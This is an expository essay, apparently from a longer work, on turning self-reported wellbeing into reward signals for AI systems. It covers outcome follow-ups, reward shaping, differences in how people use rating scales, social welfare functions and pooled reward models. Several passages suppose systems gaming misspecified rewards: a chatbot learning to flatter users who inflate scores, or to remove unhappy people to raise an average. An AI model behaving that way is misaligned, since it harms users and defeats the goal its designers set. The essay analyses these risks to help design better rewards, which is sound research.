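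Waiting three weeks and asking people whether the advice had helped would have made it look better. People who had followed the advice rated how much better it had made them feel about one point higher, on a five-point scale, than those who hadn't, and their wellbeing had also improved more. But both differences were about as large among people who had only discussed hobbies, so they may reflect the kind of person who follows advice. The engineer therefore needs a randomised comparison as well as a delay.

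The trial had no group that went without a conversation, so it can't show whether either conversation was better than none. It also covered only one session. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day trial with 992 people, in which views of an AI's competence and usefulness, and the sense of closeness to it, changed mainly with repeated use rather than with personalisation. An engineer who saw such ratings rise after adding a memory feature might credit the feature for a rise caused only by familiarity.

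### Training on later outcomes

*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argues that AI companies should offer users the choice of at least one widely accessible mode that the companies train and test for long-term wellbeing. Its example is someone who keeps asking whether a love interest's ambiguous signals mean anything. The reply "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may be true, but repeated for weeks, it can stop the person from facing the situation. A reward for single replies doesn't measure that harm. The paper describes three kinds of signal that could measure it.

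The easiest signal to collect is a score for each reply, based on behaviour that psychologists link to wellbeing. A reply might earn credit for helping the user tolerate uncertainty, inviting her to consider the other person's view, or offering sympathy without endorsing her interpretation. Engineers can score replies immediately, but researchers first have to check that these behaviours lead to better outcomes. Otherwise a chatbot might learn to ask "How do you think Ben sees it?" in every conversation, even when it doesn't help.

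Another option, which takes more resources, is to use a model that predicts the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation and reward each reply by the change in the prediction. Suppose the model predicts that Ana will rate the outcome of her quarrel with Ben at 4. After the chatbot's first reply it predicts 6, and after the second it predicts 5. Three weeks later she rates the outcome at 7. Ignoring discounting, the first reply earns +2, the second earns −1, and her final answer adds 7 − 5 = 2. The total is 3, which equals her answer minus the first prediction. The chatbot can't change the first prediction, so it can raise the total only by improving Ana's answer.

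This technique, potential-based shaping, delivers rewards earlier without changing which behaviour earns the most reward. It has the same form as Daswani and Leike's definition of happiness, with the model's predictions in place of the person's expectations. The guarantee holds only if the final answer arrives. If the engineer drops the follow-up to save money, the total reward is the last prediction minus the first, and the chatbot learns to do whatever raises the last prediction. Anderson and colleagues also stress that shaping doesn't define a good outcome, so someone has to specify one beforehand.

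The most expensive signal comes from comparing whole conversations and preferring those that ended in less regret or more clarity. The engineer doesn't need to work out which reply made the difference, but many things besides the chatbot affect how people's lives go. Suppose a better style of advice improves outcomes by 0.05 standard deviations. If the engineer randomly pairs users who got that advice with users who didn't, those who got it will report the better outcome in only about 51% of pairs. Regret is also a judgement about the past, so it may be subject to some of the biases of memory.

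Anderson and colleagues would not let any of these signals dominate the reward. They want separate targets for helpfulness, truthfulness and the user's control over her own decisions, with explicit limits on unjustified agreement and manipulation.

### Feasibility, privacy and paternalism

Follow-up answers may be too sparse, biased and specific to train on. Anderson and colleagues reply that companies already train on substitutes such as engagement, which also have long-term effects on people's lives and which nobody audits. That is a fair criticism of engagement, but it doesn't make a noisy signal usable. Luettgau and colleagues had over 2,000 participants and a battery of questionnaires, and at the follow-up they still couldn't distinguish the effects of personal advice from those of a chat about hobbies. Anderson and colleagues are more convincing when they propose using follow-ups to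 evaluate models first, and to train them only where researchers have validated the measure.

Follow-ups also raise a privacy concern. To learn from one, a company has to connect what Ana says about her life with a conversation about her problems, perhaps weeks after she had it. Anderson and colleagues want companies to collect as little data as possible, and only from people who agree. This protects those who decline, but their missing answers can bias what the model learns.

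The paternalism objection is that any long-term goal reflects somebody's view of a good life, and that a chatbot that pushes back can become coercive. Anderson and colleagues respond by proposing that users choose the AI's role. A concierge carries out requests, a collaborator thinks a problem through with the user, and a coach challenges her. The AI would briefly explain any disagreement by referring to the user's own goals or the evidence, and she could overrule it or switch roles. They concede that defaults and labels would still steer people, and say that someone should audit those too.

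Suppose Ana chooses the coach in January and wants to skip a training session in March. The coach reminds her of the race she entered, then cancels the session if she insists. She can overrule the coach, but she had no say in which outcome it was trained to improve. If the company chose low regret, the coach may have learned to talk people out of races they will probably lose. The company could also let Ana choose the outcome, such as progress towards a goal of her own. That would answer more of the objection, but her score and Ben's would no longer measure the same thing.

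## Whether two people's scores mean the same

After a month with the app, Ana's life satisfaction score has risen from 4 to 6 and Ben's from 7 to 8. The app seems to have done twice as much for Ana, and Ben still seems better off than she is. Both conclusions depend on scale use, the way each of them translates a feeling into a number.

### Spacing, size and zero

These numbers can be misleading in three ways. Ana's points may be unequally spaced, so that her life has to improve more to get from 4 to 5 than from 5 to 6. One point may represent a larger or smaller change in wellbeing for Ana than for Ben. Their zeros may also differ, so that Ben would give a 3 to a life Ana would give a 0. Some calculations are still valid when some of these problems are present.

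| Question | Equal spacing | Points of the same size | Same zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two evenings did Ana enjoy more? | not needed | not needed | not needed |
| Which activity does Ana enjoy more on average? | needed | not needed | not needed |
| Did the app help Ana more than it helped Ben? | needed | needed | not needed |
| Is Ana worse off than Ben? | not needed if they space their points alike | needed | needed |

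The zero point doesn't affect comparisons of gains, such as the rowing club's WELLBY calculation, but it matters if a system gives extra help to whoever has the lowest score. All of this assumes that one person's wellbeing can be compared with another's, which some philosophers and economists dispute.

### How respacing can reverse an average

Many surveys offer only a few ordered answers, such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy". Researchers often code them as 0, 1 and 2, although nobody has shown that the two steps are equal. Bond and Lang (2019) argue in *The sad truth about happiness scales* that other codes that keep the answers in the same order can reverse which of two groups appears happier on average.

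Suppose 40% of group X answer 0 and 60% answer 2, while everyone in group Y answers 1.

| | Coded 0, 1, 2 | Coded 0, 4, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of X | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 | 0.6 × 5 = 3 |
| Average of Y | 1 | 4 |

To see why the order flips, multiply the size of each step by the share of people who are above it. The lower step counts for 60% of X and all of Y, and the upper step for 60% of X and none of Y. X's lead over Y is therefore

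0.6 × upper step − 0.4 × lower step

which turns negative once the lower step is more than 1.5 times as large as the upper one. If X had more people than Y above both steps, no choice of codes could put Y ahead.

Even that wouldn't satisfy Bond and Lang, because people who give the same answer can still differ in how happy they are. Researchers often deal with this by assuming that happiness in each group follows a bell curve, then estimating each curve's average and spread. But one can stretch a bell curve too. If we replace every happiness level h with e^(ch), everyone keeps their rank, and the average becomes

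e^(cμ + c²σ²/2)

where μ is the old average and σ the old standard deviation. Take one group with an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, and another with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.2. The first group is ahead at the start, but the second overtakes it once c exceeds 0.91. Stretching the top of the scale favours the group with the wider spread, and stretching the bottom counts against it. A ranking is safe from both only if the two spreads are exactly equal.

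Bond and Lang report that transformations they consider plausible reverse standard results in nine areas of happiness research, including the effects of marriage, children and disability. Their companion paper, *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results*, lists all nine. They also tested whether different groups share a reporting function (a rule for turning feelings into answers) and consistently rejected the idea.

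### How unequal the spacing is

A respacing that would reverse a result may not match how anyone actually spaces their answers. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2026) tries to measure how people space them. Its index, C, is the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring answers, divided by the largest value that standard deviation could have. C is 0 when the gaps are equal and 1 when one gap covers the whole range. The codes 0, 4 and 5 have a C of 0.6, and the mildest respacing that brings X and Y level has a C of 0.2.

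British and American adults answered a life satisfaction question, then placed the numbers from 0 to 10 along a line to show how far apart they had taken them to be. The markers started in random positions so that the layout didn't suggest an answer. Among the 883 people who passed the checks, C averaged about 0.17, and about 36% said they had meant the gaps to be equal. People may draw a tidier scale than the one they use, but methods that don't rely on drawing gave similar results. One compared people's ratings of how tall they were with their height in centimetres, and gave a C of about 0.14.

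Kaiser and Lepinteur recalculated 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers. If any respacing is allowed, about 60% of the estimates can change sign, such as from a benefit to a harm. If respacing is limited to the mild amount people seem to use, about 25% can. Almost none of the papers' main findings that were statistically significant at the 5% level can change sign. Bond and Lang are therefore right that respacing can reverse results, but in practice this is mostly a risk for weak ones.

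The sizes of effects are much less certain than their signs. In American data, equal spacing implies that someone on the median income would need about $226,000 a year to make up for being unemployed. Allowing C to reach 0.2 gives a range of $186,000 to $312,000. This is a problem for a learning system, which often has to choose between two actions that both help. If X and Y were the users of two versions of a chatbot, respacing slightly stronger than average would be enough to change which version scores higher.

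Kaiser and Oswald found that people become more likely to leave a job, a home or a partner as their satisfaction falls, and that the relationship is roughly linear. This is some evidence that the points on the scale are evenly spaced. If the step from 2 to 3 were four times as large as the step from 8 to 9, we would expect it to have about four times the effect on how many people leave. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the effect of feelings on leaving could also be nonlinear, in a way that offsets uneven spacing. The finding also concerns averages, so it doesn't establish that Ana's 3 means the same as Ben's.

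Another reply is to compare medians, because their order stays the same however far apart the answers are placed on the scale. X's median is "very happy" and Y's is "pretty happy". But X's median would be the same even if 49% of its members gave the lowest answer, so a system rewarded for the median would get no extra reward for helping them.

Another approach, by Liu and Netzer, uses the time people take to answer. People tend to decide faster when their feeling is far from the boundary between two answers, so their speed helps show how feelings differ among people who give the same answer.

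### Why people might read the scale alike

Even if the points on Ana's scale were equally spaced, each could be twice the size of Ben's. Plant wants to compare projects by how much they raise people's life satisfaction, so he needs the points to be about the same size for different people. He argues that we should expect this because of how people communicate.

A scale from 0 to 10 is vague, and people who answer want to be understood. They can't agree beforehand on what the numbers mean, so they choose the reading they expect others to choose, much as two people who lose each other in a strange city might both head for the main station. The economist Thomas Schelling called such default choices focal points. Plant proposes that people unconsciously treat the ends of the scale as realistic limits, so that 10 is the happiest anyone actually feels, and space the numbers in between equally.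 If everyone does this, and happiness itself comes in amounts, then the steps on the scale are equal, and their size and the zero point are the same for everyone.

He doesn't need the agreement to be perfect, since a slightly inaccurate measure is still useful. If some people could feel much more strongly than others, the same realistic limits would represent different strengths of feeling for them. He thinks such large differences are unlikely, because evolution should have kept people's sensitivity within a range that helps them survive. Any remaining differences should be random and average out in large groups.

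Plant admits the evidence is fairly thin and calls his conclusion tentative. Kaiser and Lepinteur's results roughly support his prediction about spacing. The prediction that people use the same limits is harder to defend, because Bond and Lang's tests rejected a common reporting function. Averaging out also helps a government more than it helps an app that has to decide between Ana and Ben.

People can also change their minds about where the limits of the scale are. The post *shifts in subjective well being scales* describes someone who rates herself 8 out of 10 until an experience persuades her that life could be far better. She now considers herself 8 out of 50, although nothing has got worse, so she would answer 1.6 on the original 10-point scale. Even if her life then improved by half, to 12 out of 50, she would answer only 2.4, and a system that had helped her would receive less reward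 than when she answered 8.

### Correcting with imaginary people

If scale use does differ, researchers can try to measure it by asking everyone to rate the same thing. The older method uses anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary people whose wellbeing the respondent rates. On a slider from 0 to 10, say Ana gives a hard life 2 and a comfortable one 8, while Ben gives them 5.6 and 7.4. Ben's ratings are 1.8 apart and Ana's are 6 apart, so a difference that Ana reports as one point is 0.3 points to Ben. If Ben rates his own life 6.5, his answer on Ana's scale is

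2 + (6.5 − 5.6) / 0.3 = 5.

This works only if Ana and Ben picture the two lives the same way and rate imaginary people by the standard they use for themselves. The economist Angus Deaton doubts that people do this. People differ in how well they can imagine someone else's situation, and a vignette leaves out details that readers may fill in from their own lives.

One vignette in a study by Angelini and colleagues describes John, a 63-year-old widower with a heart condition, just enough money and regular visits from his grandchildren. About 30% of Germans rated him satisfied or very satisfied with his life, and another 30% rated him dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. The vignette method has to treat this as a difference in scale use, as if one person's "satisfied" meant another's "dissatisfied". Plant finds it more plausible that people disagree about John, and he is probably right. In that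 case, the method would adjust answers that needed no correction.

### Correcting with grey circles

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, reduce this problem by also asking questions that can be answered without empathy. Their calibration questions should have the same true answer for everyone. People rated how dark a circle was, how curvy a line was and how large a region looked on the map of a fictional continent, using the same 0-to-100 slider as for questions about their own lives. The survey had nine visual questions and nine vignettes, and the analysis covered 3,358 American online workers.

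Leaving out random error, the model of a person's answer is

answer = 60 + shifter + stretcher × (w − 60)

where w is what people on average would answer about the same thing. The shifter moves all of a person's answers up or down, and the stretcher spreads them out or squeezes them together around 60. That centre is the value that fitted the data best.

Shifters had a standard deviation of 7.9 points, or about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 10. About 95% of stretchers were between 0.4 and 1.6. Two people at the ends of that range, both with a shifter of 0, would give ratings of 68 and 92 to a life that people rate 80 on average. When the researchers surveyed people again, typically seven weeks later, nearly 90% of the variation in stretchers had persisted, but only about half of the variation in shifters did. How much of the scale someone uses seems to be a fairly stable habit. Age, income, education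 and other background facts explained only 14% of the variation in stretchers and 7% of that in shifters, so an engineer can't guess them from a user's profile.

The method assumes that people who use extreme numbers when rating circles also use them when rating their lives. The direct evidence is modest. The spread of a person's answers to the visual questions correlated at only 0.12 with the spread of their answers about wellbeing. For the vignettes, the correlation was 0.46, but people may have projected their own lives onto the vignettes. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three fifths of the differences in scale use carry over from one topic to another, so the correction is incomplete.

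A check on height was more encouraging. Respondents rated how tall they were from 0 to 100 and separately gave their height in feet and inches. An increase of one standard deviation in reported height went with an increase of 0.49 standard deviations in the raw rating and 0.85 in the corrected rating, where 1 would be a perfect match. For weight, the correction raised the figure from 0.40 to 0.91.

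Correcting for differences in how people use the scale barely changed the links between life satisfaction and things like income, marriage and unemployment, but it changed several of the links with anxiety. This is because different groups use the scale in much the same way near 70, the average for life satisfaction, but not near 55, the average for being free of anxiety.

The correction changed measured inequality the most, cutting the variance of wellbeing by more than half. Only about one fifth of that fall came from adjusting for scale use, and the rest came from removing random error. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation package*, one reviewer called the method a major innovation but wanted more diverse and reliable samples.

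### What this does to training

Suppose Ana uses the whole scale from 0 to 10, while Ben rates his worst days a 5 and his best an 8. The club's app can assign one hour of a coach's time to either of them. The hour would improve Ana's life by 10% of the distance between her worst and best days, and Ben's by 30% of the distance between his. If those distances are equal in actual wellbeing, Ben would benefit three times as much. But Ana's score would rise by 1 point and Ben's by 0.9, so a system trained on the raw scores would learn to give the hour to Ana.

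An app that served only Ana wouldn't have this problem, because multiplying all of her rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which action is best for her. The problem arises when users share a model, as they do with a chatbot. Suppose gushing replies make 40 people like Ana better off by 10% of their range, or 1 point each, and 60 people like Ben worse off by 10% of theirs, or 0.3 points each. The reported total rises by 40 × 1 − 60 × 0.3 = 22 points, so training would make the chatbot gush, even though the losers outnumber the winners and each loses as much as each winner gains.

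A common fix is to subtract each person's usual score, as economists do when they follow the same people over time. This removes the shifter but leaves the stretcher, so Ana would still count for more than three times as much as Ben. The engineer could also divide each person's scores by their spread. But Ben may use few numbers because his life really is steady, and dividing would then exaggerate every small change in it.

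Calibration questions could in principle distinguish a steady life from a narrow use of the scale, but they are too noisy to correct individual rewards. Even with 18 questions, the typical error in a person's estimated stretcher was 0.27. If Ben's true stretcher is 0.3, the estimate could easily be 0.57 or 0.03. Dividing a reported gain of 1 point by those estimates gives a corrected gain of 1.8 or 33, instead of the correct 3.3. Benjamin and colleagues therefore correct averages and other group statistics, not individual scores.

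An engineer could do the same when comparing two versions of a chatbot. If she assigns them to users at random, the shifters balance out, and with an average stretcher of 1,

average reported gain = average felt gain + covariance of stretcher and felt gain.

The covariance is zero if people who use more of the scale gain no more than anyone else. A system trained on raw scores tends to make it positive, because helping those people earns the most reward. Asking a sample of users the calibration questions before and after training would show whether this has happened.

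## Combining many people's wellbeing into one reward

The rowing club's app has to choose one training timetable for everyone. It has three options and predicts, on a scale from 0 to 10, how satisfied three members would be with each.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Ben | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Mei | 5 | 6.5 | 7 |

Ben and Mei would both vote for C, but A has the highest total (20, against 17.5 for B and 14 for C). The app needs a single reward for each timetable, so someone has to choose a social welfare function, a rule that turns many people's wellbeing scores into one value.

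Adding up each person's wellbeing is the oldest rule for combining it, but even Bentham had doubts about it. Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, quotes his remark that "one man's happiness will never be another man's happiness", so that one might as well add 20 apples to 20 pears. Bentham still added because he thought political reasoning would be impossible without it.

### Whether wellbeing adds up across people

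In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), the British economist Lionel Robbins argued that nobody can test whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. People can't look into each other's minds, and a blood test wouldn't measure satisfaction. The economist William Stanley Jevons had said in the 19th century that he saw no way to compare feelings in different minds (quoted in Narens and Luce, 1983). Robbins didn't forbid such comparisons, but he held that anyone who makes them is adding an ethical assumption that economics can't supply, such as that people have an equal capacity for satisfaction.

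The best-known argument for adding comes from John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Suppose each person ranks gambles by their expected utility, society does the same, and society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every person is. Harsanyi proved that social welfare must then be a weighted sum:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃ + …

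A coin toss that gives Ana 1 and Ben 0 on heads, and the reverse on tails, shows why. Each expects 0.5, so each is indifferent between the toss and a guaranteed 0.5. Society must then be indifferent too, which means the equal outcome is worth exactly the average of the two unequal ones. A rule with any bonus for equality would give the equal outcome a higher value, so the conditions exclude such rules.

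An egalitarian can reject that step because the toss, unlike the guarantee, is certain to leave either Ana or Ben with nothing. Society might reasonably care about this even if neither of them does.

The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. If we double all of Ana's utilities and halve her weight, W stays the same, so the comparison between people depends on how we choose the weights. Harsanyi made this comparison by imagining an observer who has an equal chance of being each person, with that person's tastes as well as circumstances. She prefers whatever gives the highest average utility. But to work out that average, she has to judge whether being Ana under timetable A is better than being Ben under timetable C. Harsanyi believed that people are similar enough at a basic level for careful observers to agree on such judgments.

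The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's utilities describe how people choose between gambles and may not measure how well their lives go. A cautious person and a bold one could enjoy the same things equally and still choose different gambles.

Sen also worked out what information each rule needs. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* notes that the decision rule typically determines whether to compare people's levels of wellbeing or their gains and losses. A rule that maximizes the sum of wellbeing requires comparing gains and losses, while one that helps the worst-off first requires comparing levels.

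The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule based only on people's rankings can satisfy a few modest conditions at once. One condition is that the social ranking of two options shouldn't depend on what other options exist. Sen showed that the same impossibility holds even if we know how strongly each person prefers one option to another, as long as we can't compare those strengths between people.

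But a rough comparison may be enough, which Sen called partial comparability. Suppose one of Ana's points is worth k of Ben's or Mei's. The totals are then 10k + 10 for A, 5k + 12.5 for B and 14 for C, so A wins whenever k is above 0.5. The app doesn't need to know k exactly, but it does need some evidence about it. People use scales so differently that k could be as low as 0.25 if Ana uses far more of the scale than the other two, and then C wins.

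### Preference satisfaction and feelings

In 1995 the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that if wellbeing is preference satisfaction, as desire theorists hold, there is no acceptable way to compare it between people. On that view, a person's utility indicates only how high the world ranks in her own preferences.

According to *the impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, an AI-written summary that Hausman considers accurate, he began with people who can only rank options. Two people can be compared if both are at the top of their rankings or both are at the bottom, but positions in between are not comparable. Counting the options below each person's position doesn't solve this, because how we divide the world into options is arbitrary.

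Hausman thought that if preferences have strengths and an upper and lower limit, the zero-one rule is the only correct way to compare preference satisfaction between people. The rule gives everyone 0 at the bottom of their ranking and 1 at the top. Two people at the bottom have no preferences satisfied, so neither can be lower than the other.

The rule has the strange consequence that a person can count as worse off merely because she has more imagination. Suppose Ana and Ben both win the club regatta. Ben can imagine nothing better, so he scores 1, but Ana scores well below 1 because she can imagine winning an Olympic medal. Hausman concluded that we should give up the idea that wellbeing is preference satisfaction.

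If wellbeing is a feeling, this argument no longer applies. Ana's worst pain can be more intense than Ben's, just as her scream can be louder, so we don't have to put both at 0. There is a true answer to how their pains compare, though it is hard to find. Robbins's objection about evidence still applies, but it is a reason to be uncertain about k, and the timetable example shows that we can sometimes act sensibly without knowing k.

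Weintraub's *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, a critical note on Hausman's paper, disputes his case for the zero-one rule. It also argues that if we must reject every view of wellbeing that can't support ethically acceptable comparisons, other plausible views are at risk too, possibly including hedonism.

### Five rules for the same three people

Let uᵢ(x) be person i's score for option x. Here are five ways to combine the scores:

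- Sum: Σ uᵢ(x)
- Range-normalised sum: Σ (uᵢ(x) − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ), where minᵢ and maxᵢ are the person's lowest and highest scores for the available options
- Variance-normalised sum: Σ (uᵢ(x) − meanᵢ) / sdᵢ, using the mean and standard deviation of the person's scores
- Nash product: the product of uᵢ(x) − zᵢ over everyone, where zᵢ is the person's zero point
- Leximin: pick the option whose worst-off person has the highest score, and if options tie, compare the next worst-off person, and so on

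With every zero point at 0, the timetables come out like this:

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 20 | 17.5 | 14 | A |
| Range-normalised sum | 1 | 1.75 | 2 | C |
| Variance-normalised sum | −1.37 | 0.39 | 0.98 | C |
| Nash product | 250 | 195 | 0 | A |
| Leximin (scores from lowest to highest) | 5, 5, 10 | 5, 6, 6.5 | 0, 7, 7 | B |

Nobody's feelings differ between the rows. The rules disagree because they make different assumptions about Ana, Ben and Mei.

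The plain sum treats everyone's points as the same size. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) points out that this favours whoever has the most magnified scores. If Ben reported 25, 30 and 35 for the same feelings, the totals would be 40, 41.5 and 42, and he would get C.

Range normalisation prevents this by assuming that the gap between the best and worst options matters equally to everyone. Ana's 10-point gap and Ben's 2-point gap both become 1. That is fair if Ana just uses bigger numbers. But if C clashes with her job and would end her rowing, while Ben just likes a later start, normalisation removes the most important information in the table, which is that Ana has much more at stake.

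Aziz lists several reasons for normalising utilities, including that it gives everyone an equal say and removes the benefit of exaggerating. Normalising also provides a guarantee that requires no comparison between people. Timetable B scores 1.75 out of a possible 2, or 87.5%, so no other timetable could give everyone more than 1/0.875 ≈ 1.14 times what B gives them, counting from each person's worst option. This holds however each person scales their scores. The guarantee is fairly weak because an option can meet it and still be very bad for one person.

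The range-normalised sum also violates Arrow's condition about other options. Suppose someone adds timetable D, at four in the morning, which all three score 0. Ben's and Mei's ranges grow from 2 points to 7, so their preference for C over A counts for less. The new totals are 2.43 for A, 2.29 for B and 2 for C, so adding a timetable that nobody wants changes the winner from C to A. Hausman's zero-one rule avoids this by setting each person's range from everything they have conceived of instead of the available options, but no app could ask people about all of that.

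Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) also used normalisation in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. They asked people to compare possible results of a system for allocating donor hearts, such as fewer deaths on the waiting list or better survival after a transplant. They then rescaled the weights each person put on these goals to a fixed total, which keeps her priorities but not how much she cares about the decision overall. Measured by the combined weights, their policy achieved 95% of what was possible with hindsight, compared with 66% for the current American policy.

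Variance normalisation assumes that everyone's scores really vary by the same amount across the options. It uses all the scores, not only the highest and lowest, so listing several near-copies of a timetable can change the winner. Adding D also changes the winner from C to A.

The units of each person's scores don't affect how the Nash product ranks the timetables, because doubling Ben's scores doubles the product for every timetable. It treats equal proportional gains as equally valuable, so raising Ana from 1 to 2 counts as much as raising Ben from 4 to 8. However, the ranking depends heavily on where each person's zero is set. If we put each person's zero at their worst option, A and C both score 0 and B wins with 5 × 1 × 1.5 = 7.5. The product also fails when scores are below zero, since multiplying two negative numbers gives a positive one.

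Leximin requires wellbeing levels to be comparable across people, but its ranking does not depend on the size of gains. The worst-off person has 5 under both A and B, so leximin compares the second-worst-off, who has 5 under A and 6 under B, and ranks B higher. B would still rank higher if Ana's wellbeing under A were 1,000.

### Averages, totals and who counts

For a fixed group, the average and the total always rank options in the same order. The rankings can differ when the system can affect who is in the group.

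Average wellbeing can rise when unhappy people leave, as it did when the app's unhappy users deleted it. It also rises when someone with a good life leaves, if her wellbeing is below the average. In a group that averages 8, for example, losing someone at 7 raises the average. With a system more powerful than an app, people could leave the average by dying rather than by closing an account.

The total falls when anyone with a score above zero leaves, so a system that maximises it gains nothing by removing people whose scores are positive but below average. But the total also rises when people with positive scores are added. A thousand people at 8 total 8,000, and ten thousand at 1 total 10,000, so the system would choose the larger, much less happy population. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion.

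The total also depends on where zero is. Answers to a life satisfaction question never go below 0, so a system that adds them up can raise the total by creating miserable people. If the engineer makes 5 the zero point, creating someone who would answer 3 lowers the total by 2, as it probably should. But removing a person who already answers 3 now raises the total by 2, which gives the system an incentive to get rid of unhappy people.

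An engineer can avoid both problems by listing the people who count before the system acts and keeping them on the list whatever happens. Bill Hibbard, who had earlier proposed rewarding machines for human happiness, took this approach in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015). In his design, an AI learns a model of every person, shows each modelled person a simulated future and asks them to rate it from 0 to 1. The AI's reward is the average rating.

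The list contains only the people alive when the AI starts acting, so the AI gains nothing by creating others who are easier to please. Anyone who dies stays on the list with a rating of 0. This removes the reward for killing unhappy people, but it protects the unhappiest only weakly, because the death of someone who would rate her future 0 anyway doesn't lower the average.

A fixed list also leaves out everyone born later. Hibbard suggests letting the current members decide by consensus whom to add, which makes newcomers' inclusion depend on the people already listed.

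Hibbard limits each person's ratings to between 0 and 1, and compares this to "one person, one vote". The limits stop anyone from reporting a huge number, but they don't equalise influence as range normalisation does. Someone whose ratings run from 0.4 to 0.6 has a fifth of the effect of someone who uses the whole scale, and Hibbard notes that a person who rates every future the same has no effect.

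Hibbard also considered rewarding the AI for the lowest rating instead of the average, in the spirit of the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities should benefit the worst-off. But if one person is inconsolable, the lowest rating never rises, so the AI has no reason to help anybody. Leximin would solve this by comparing the next-lowest rating whenever the lowest ones are tied. Hibbard chose a compromise, which averages f(u) instead of each person's rating u. The function f rises steeply at low ratings and flattens at high ones, so raising a low rating increases the reward more than raising a high one by the same amount.

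Which timetable scores highest then depends on the shape of the curve. If we divide the timetable scores by 10 and use f(u) = √u, the totals are 2.41 for A, 2.29 for B and 1.67 for C. With f(u) = 1 − (1 − u)³, they are 2.75, 2.77 and 1.95, so B ranks first instead of A. Both curves give more weight to gains for people with low ratings, and an engineer could not work out which to use from any measurement of Ana, Ben or Mei.

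### Comparing policies without comparing units

A system that infers people's rewards from their choices doesn't learn what units those rewards are in. Alamdari and colleagues therefore looked for ways to combine the rewards that would give the same answer if one person's rewards were doubled. They score a policy for each person by the share of all possible policies that the person likes no more than that one. If Ana likes a policy at least as much as 80% of the alternatives, its score for her is 0.8, whatever units her rewards are in.

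One can add these shares, which extends a voting method called the Borda count. One can also maximise the lowest share, which Alamdari and colleagues call max-quantile fairness. They prove that there is always a policy that gets a share of at least 1/e, or about 37%, from everyone.

They tested these rules in a simulation in which an inspector can check only one of five warehouses at a time. The simulated people cared about different warehouses and had rewards on different scales. The table gives results for five people who each cared about one warehouse. The researchers first rescaled each person's outcome so that 0 was the worst possible and 1 the best.

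| Rule | Inequality (Gini index, 0 = equal) | Geometric mean of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Worst-off first | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 |

Using the sum meant nearly ignoring one person. With ten people who cared about overlapping sets of warehouses, the gaps were smaller, but the Borda count and max-quantile still did better on both measures.

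The comparison somewhat favours those two rules, because rescaling the outcomes assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. If one warehouse holds medicine and another holds garden furniture, an unequal outcome might be right. Hausman's complaint about counting options also applies here, because the share of policies that Ana likes less depends on how the engineer has divided the world into actions. Splitting one action into two trivially different versions can change that share.

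### What one pooled reward model maximises

Most companies that train chatbots on human comparisons don't choose a social welfare function explicitly. They pool everyone's comparisons and fit one reward model, as if a single person had made them all. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls this person a "mythical user" and asks how well a chatbot that pleases this user serves real users.

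They assume that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every reply and picks the better of two with the probability given by the usual formula, where β again stands for consistency. Suppose 19 people out of 100 value reply A at 1 and reply B at 0, while the other 81 value B at 0.1 and A at 0. With β = 5, each of the 19 picks A 99.3% of the time, and each of the 81 picks B 62.2% of the time. B wins

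0.19 × 0.007 + 0.81 × 0.622 = 50.5%

of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher. But the average utility is 0.19 for A and only 0.081 for B. A strong preference can't raise the chance of picking A above 100%, so it counts for less than its strength.

Gölz and colleagues measure this kind of loss by distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average a method achieves, in the worst case. In the example, always giving reply B has a ratio of 0.19 / 0.081 = 2.3. They prove that if each person makes one comparison and there are many possible replies, no method can guarantee a distortion below

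(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is about 2.5 for β = 5. More people don't help, since the comparisons lack the necessary information.

If nothing limits how far the policy can move from the original model, standard training makes the policy always give the reply that wins the largest share of its comparisons. The bound on distortion is then larger than the formula above gives, but at most the square of that value. In practice, engineers usually keep the policy close to the original model, and distortion can then grow exponentially with β.

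This happens because one set of scores can't fit everybody when people disagree. The reward model is most accurate for the pairs that people compare most often. If the original model rarely produces the reply that appears in most comparisons, the policy has to choose among the others, whose scores relative to each other may be badly wrong.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback doesn't use scores. (It shares only the name with the Nash product.) It looks for a policy that at least ties with every other allowed policy when people compare the policies' replies. Gölz and colleagues prove that it achieves the best possible guarantee, even when the policy has to stay near the original model. It would still choose B in the example, because B wins more than half of the comparisons.

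These are worst cases, so they don't show how much today's chatbots lose. The analysis also assumes that different people's utilities are on one scale, which is the interpersonal comparison Robbins objected to. It assumes that everyone has the same β as well, so differences in how consistently people choose would add further errors.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (August 2026) prove that training on pooled comparisons has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as a lottery. For each question, the lottery draws one of the people who labelled it and follows that person's choice. The proof assumes that people's utilities are weighted sums of a fixed set of features, and that the questions in training resemble those in use.

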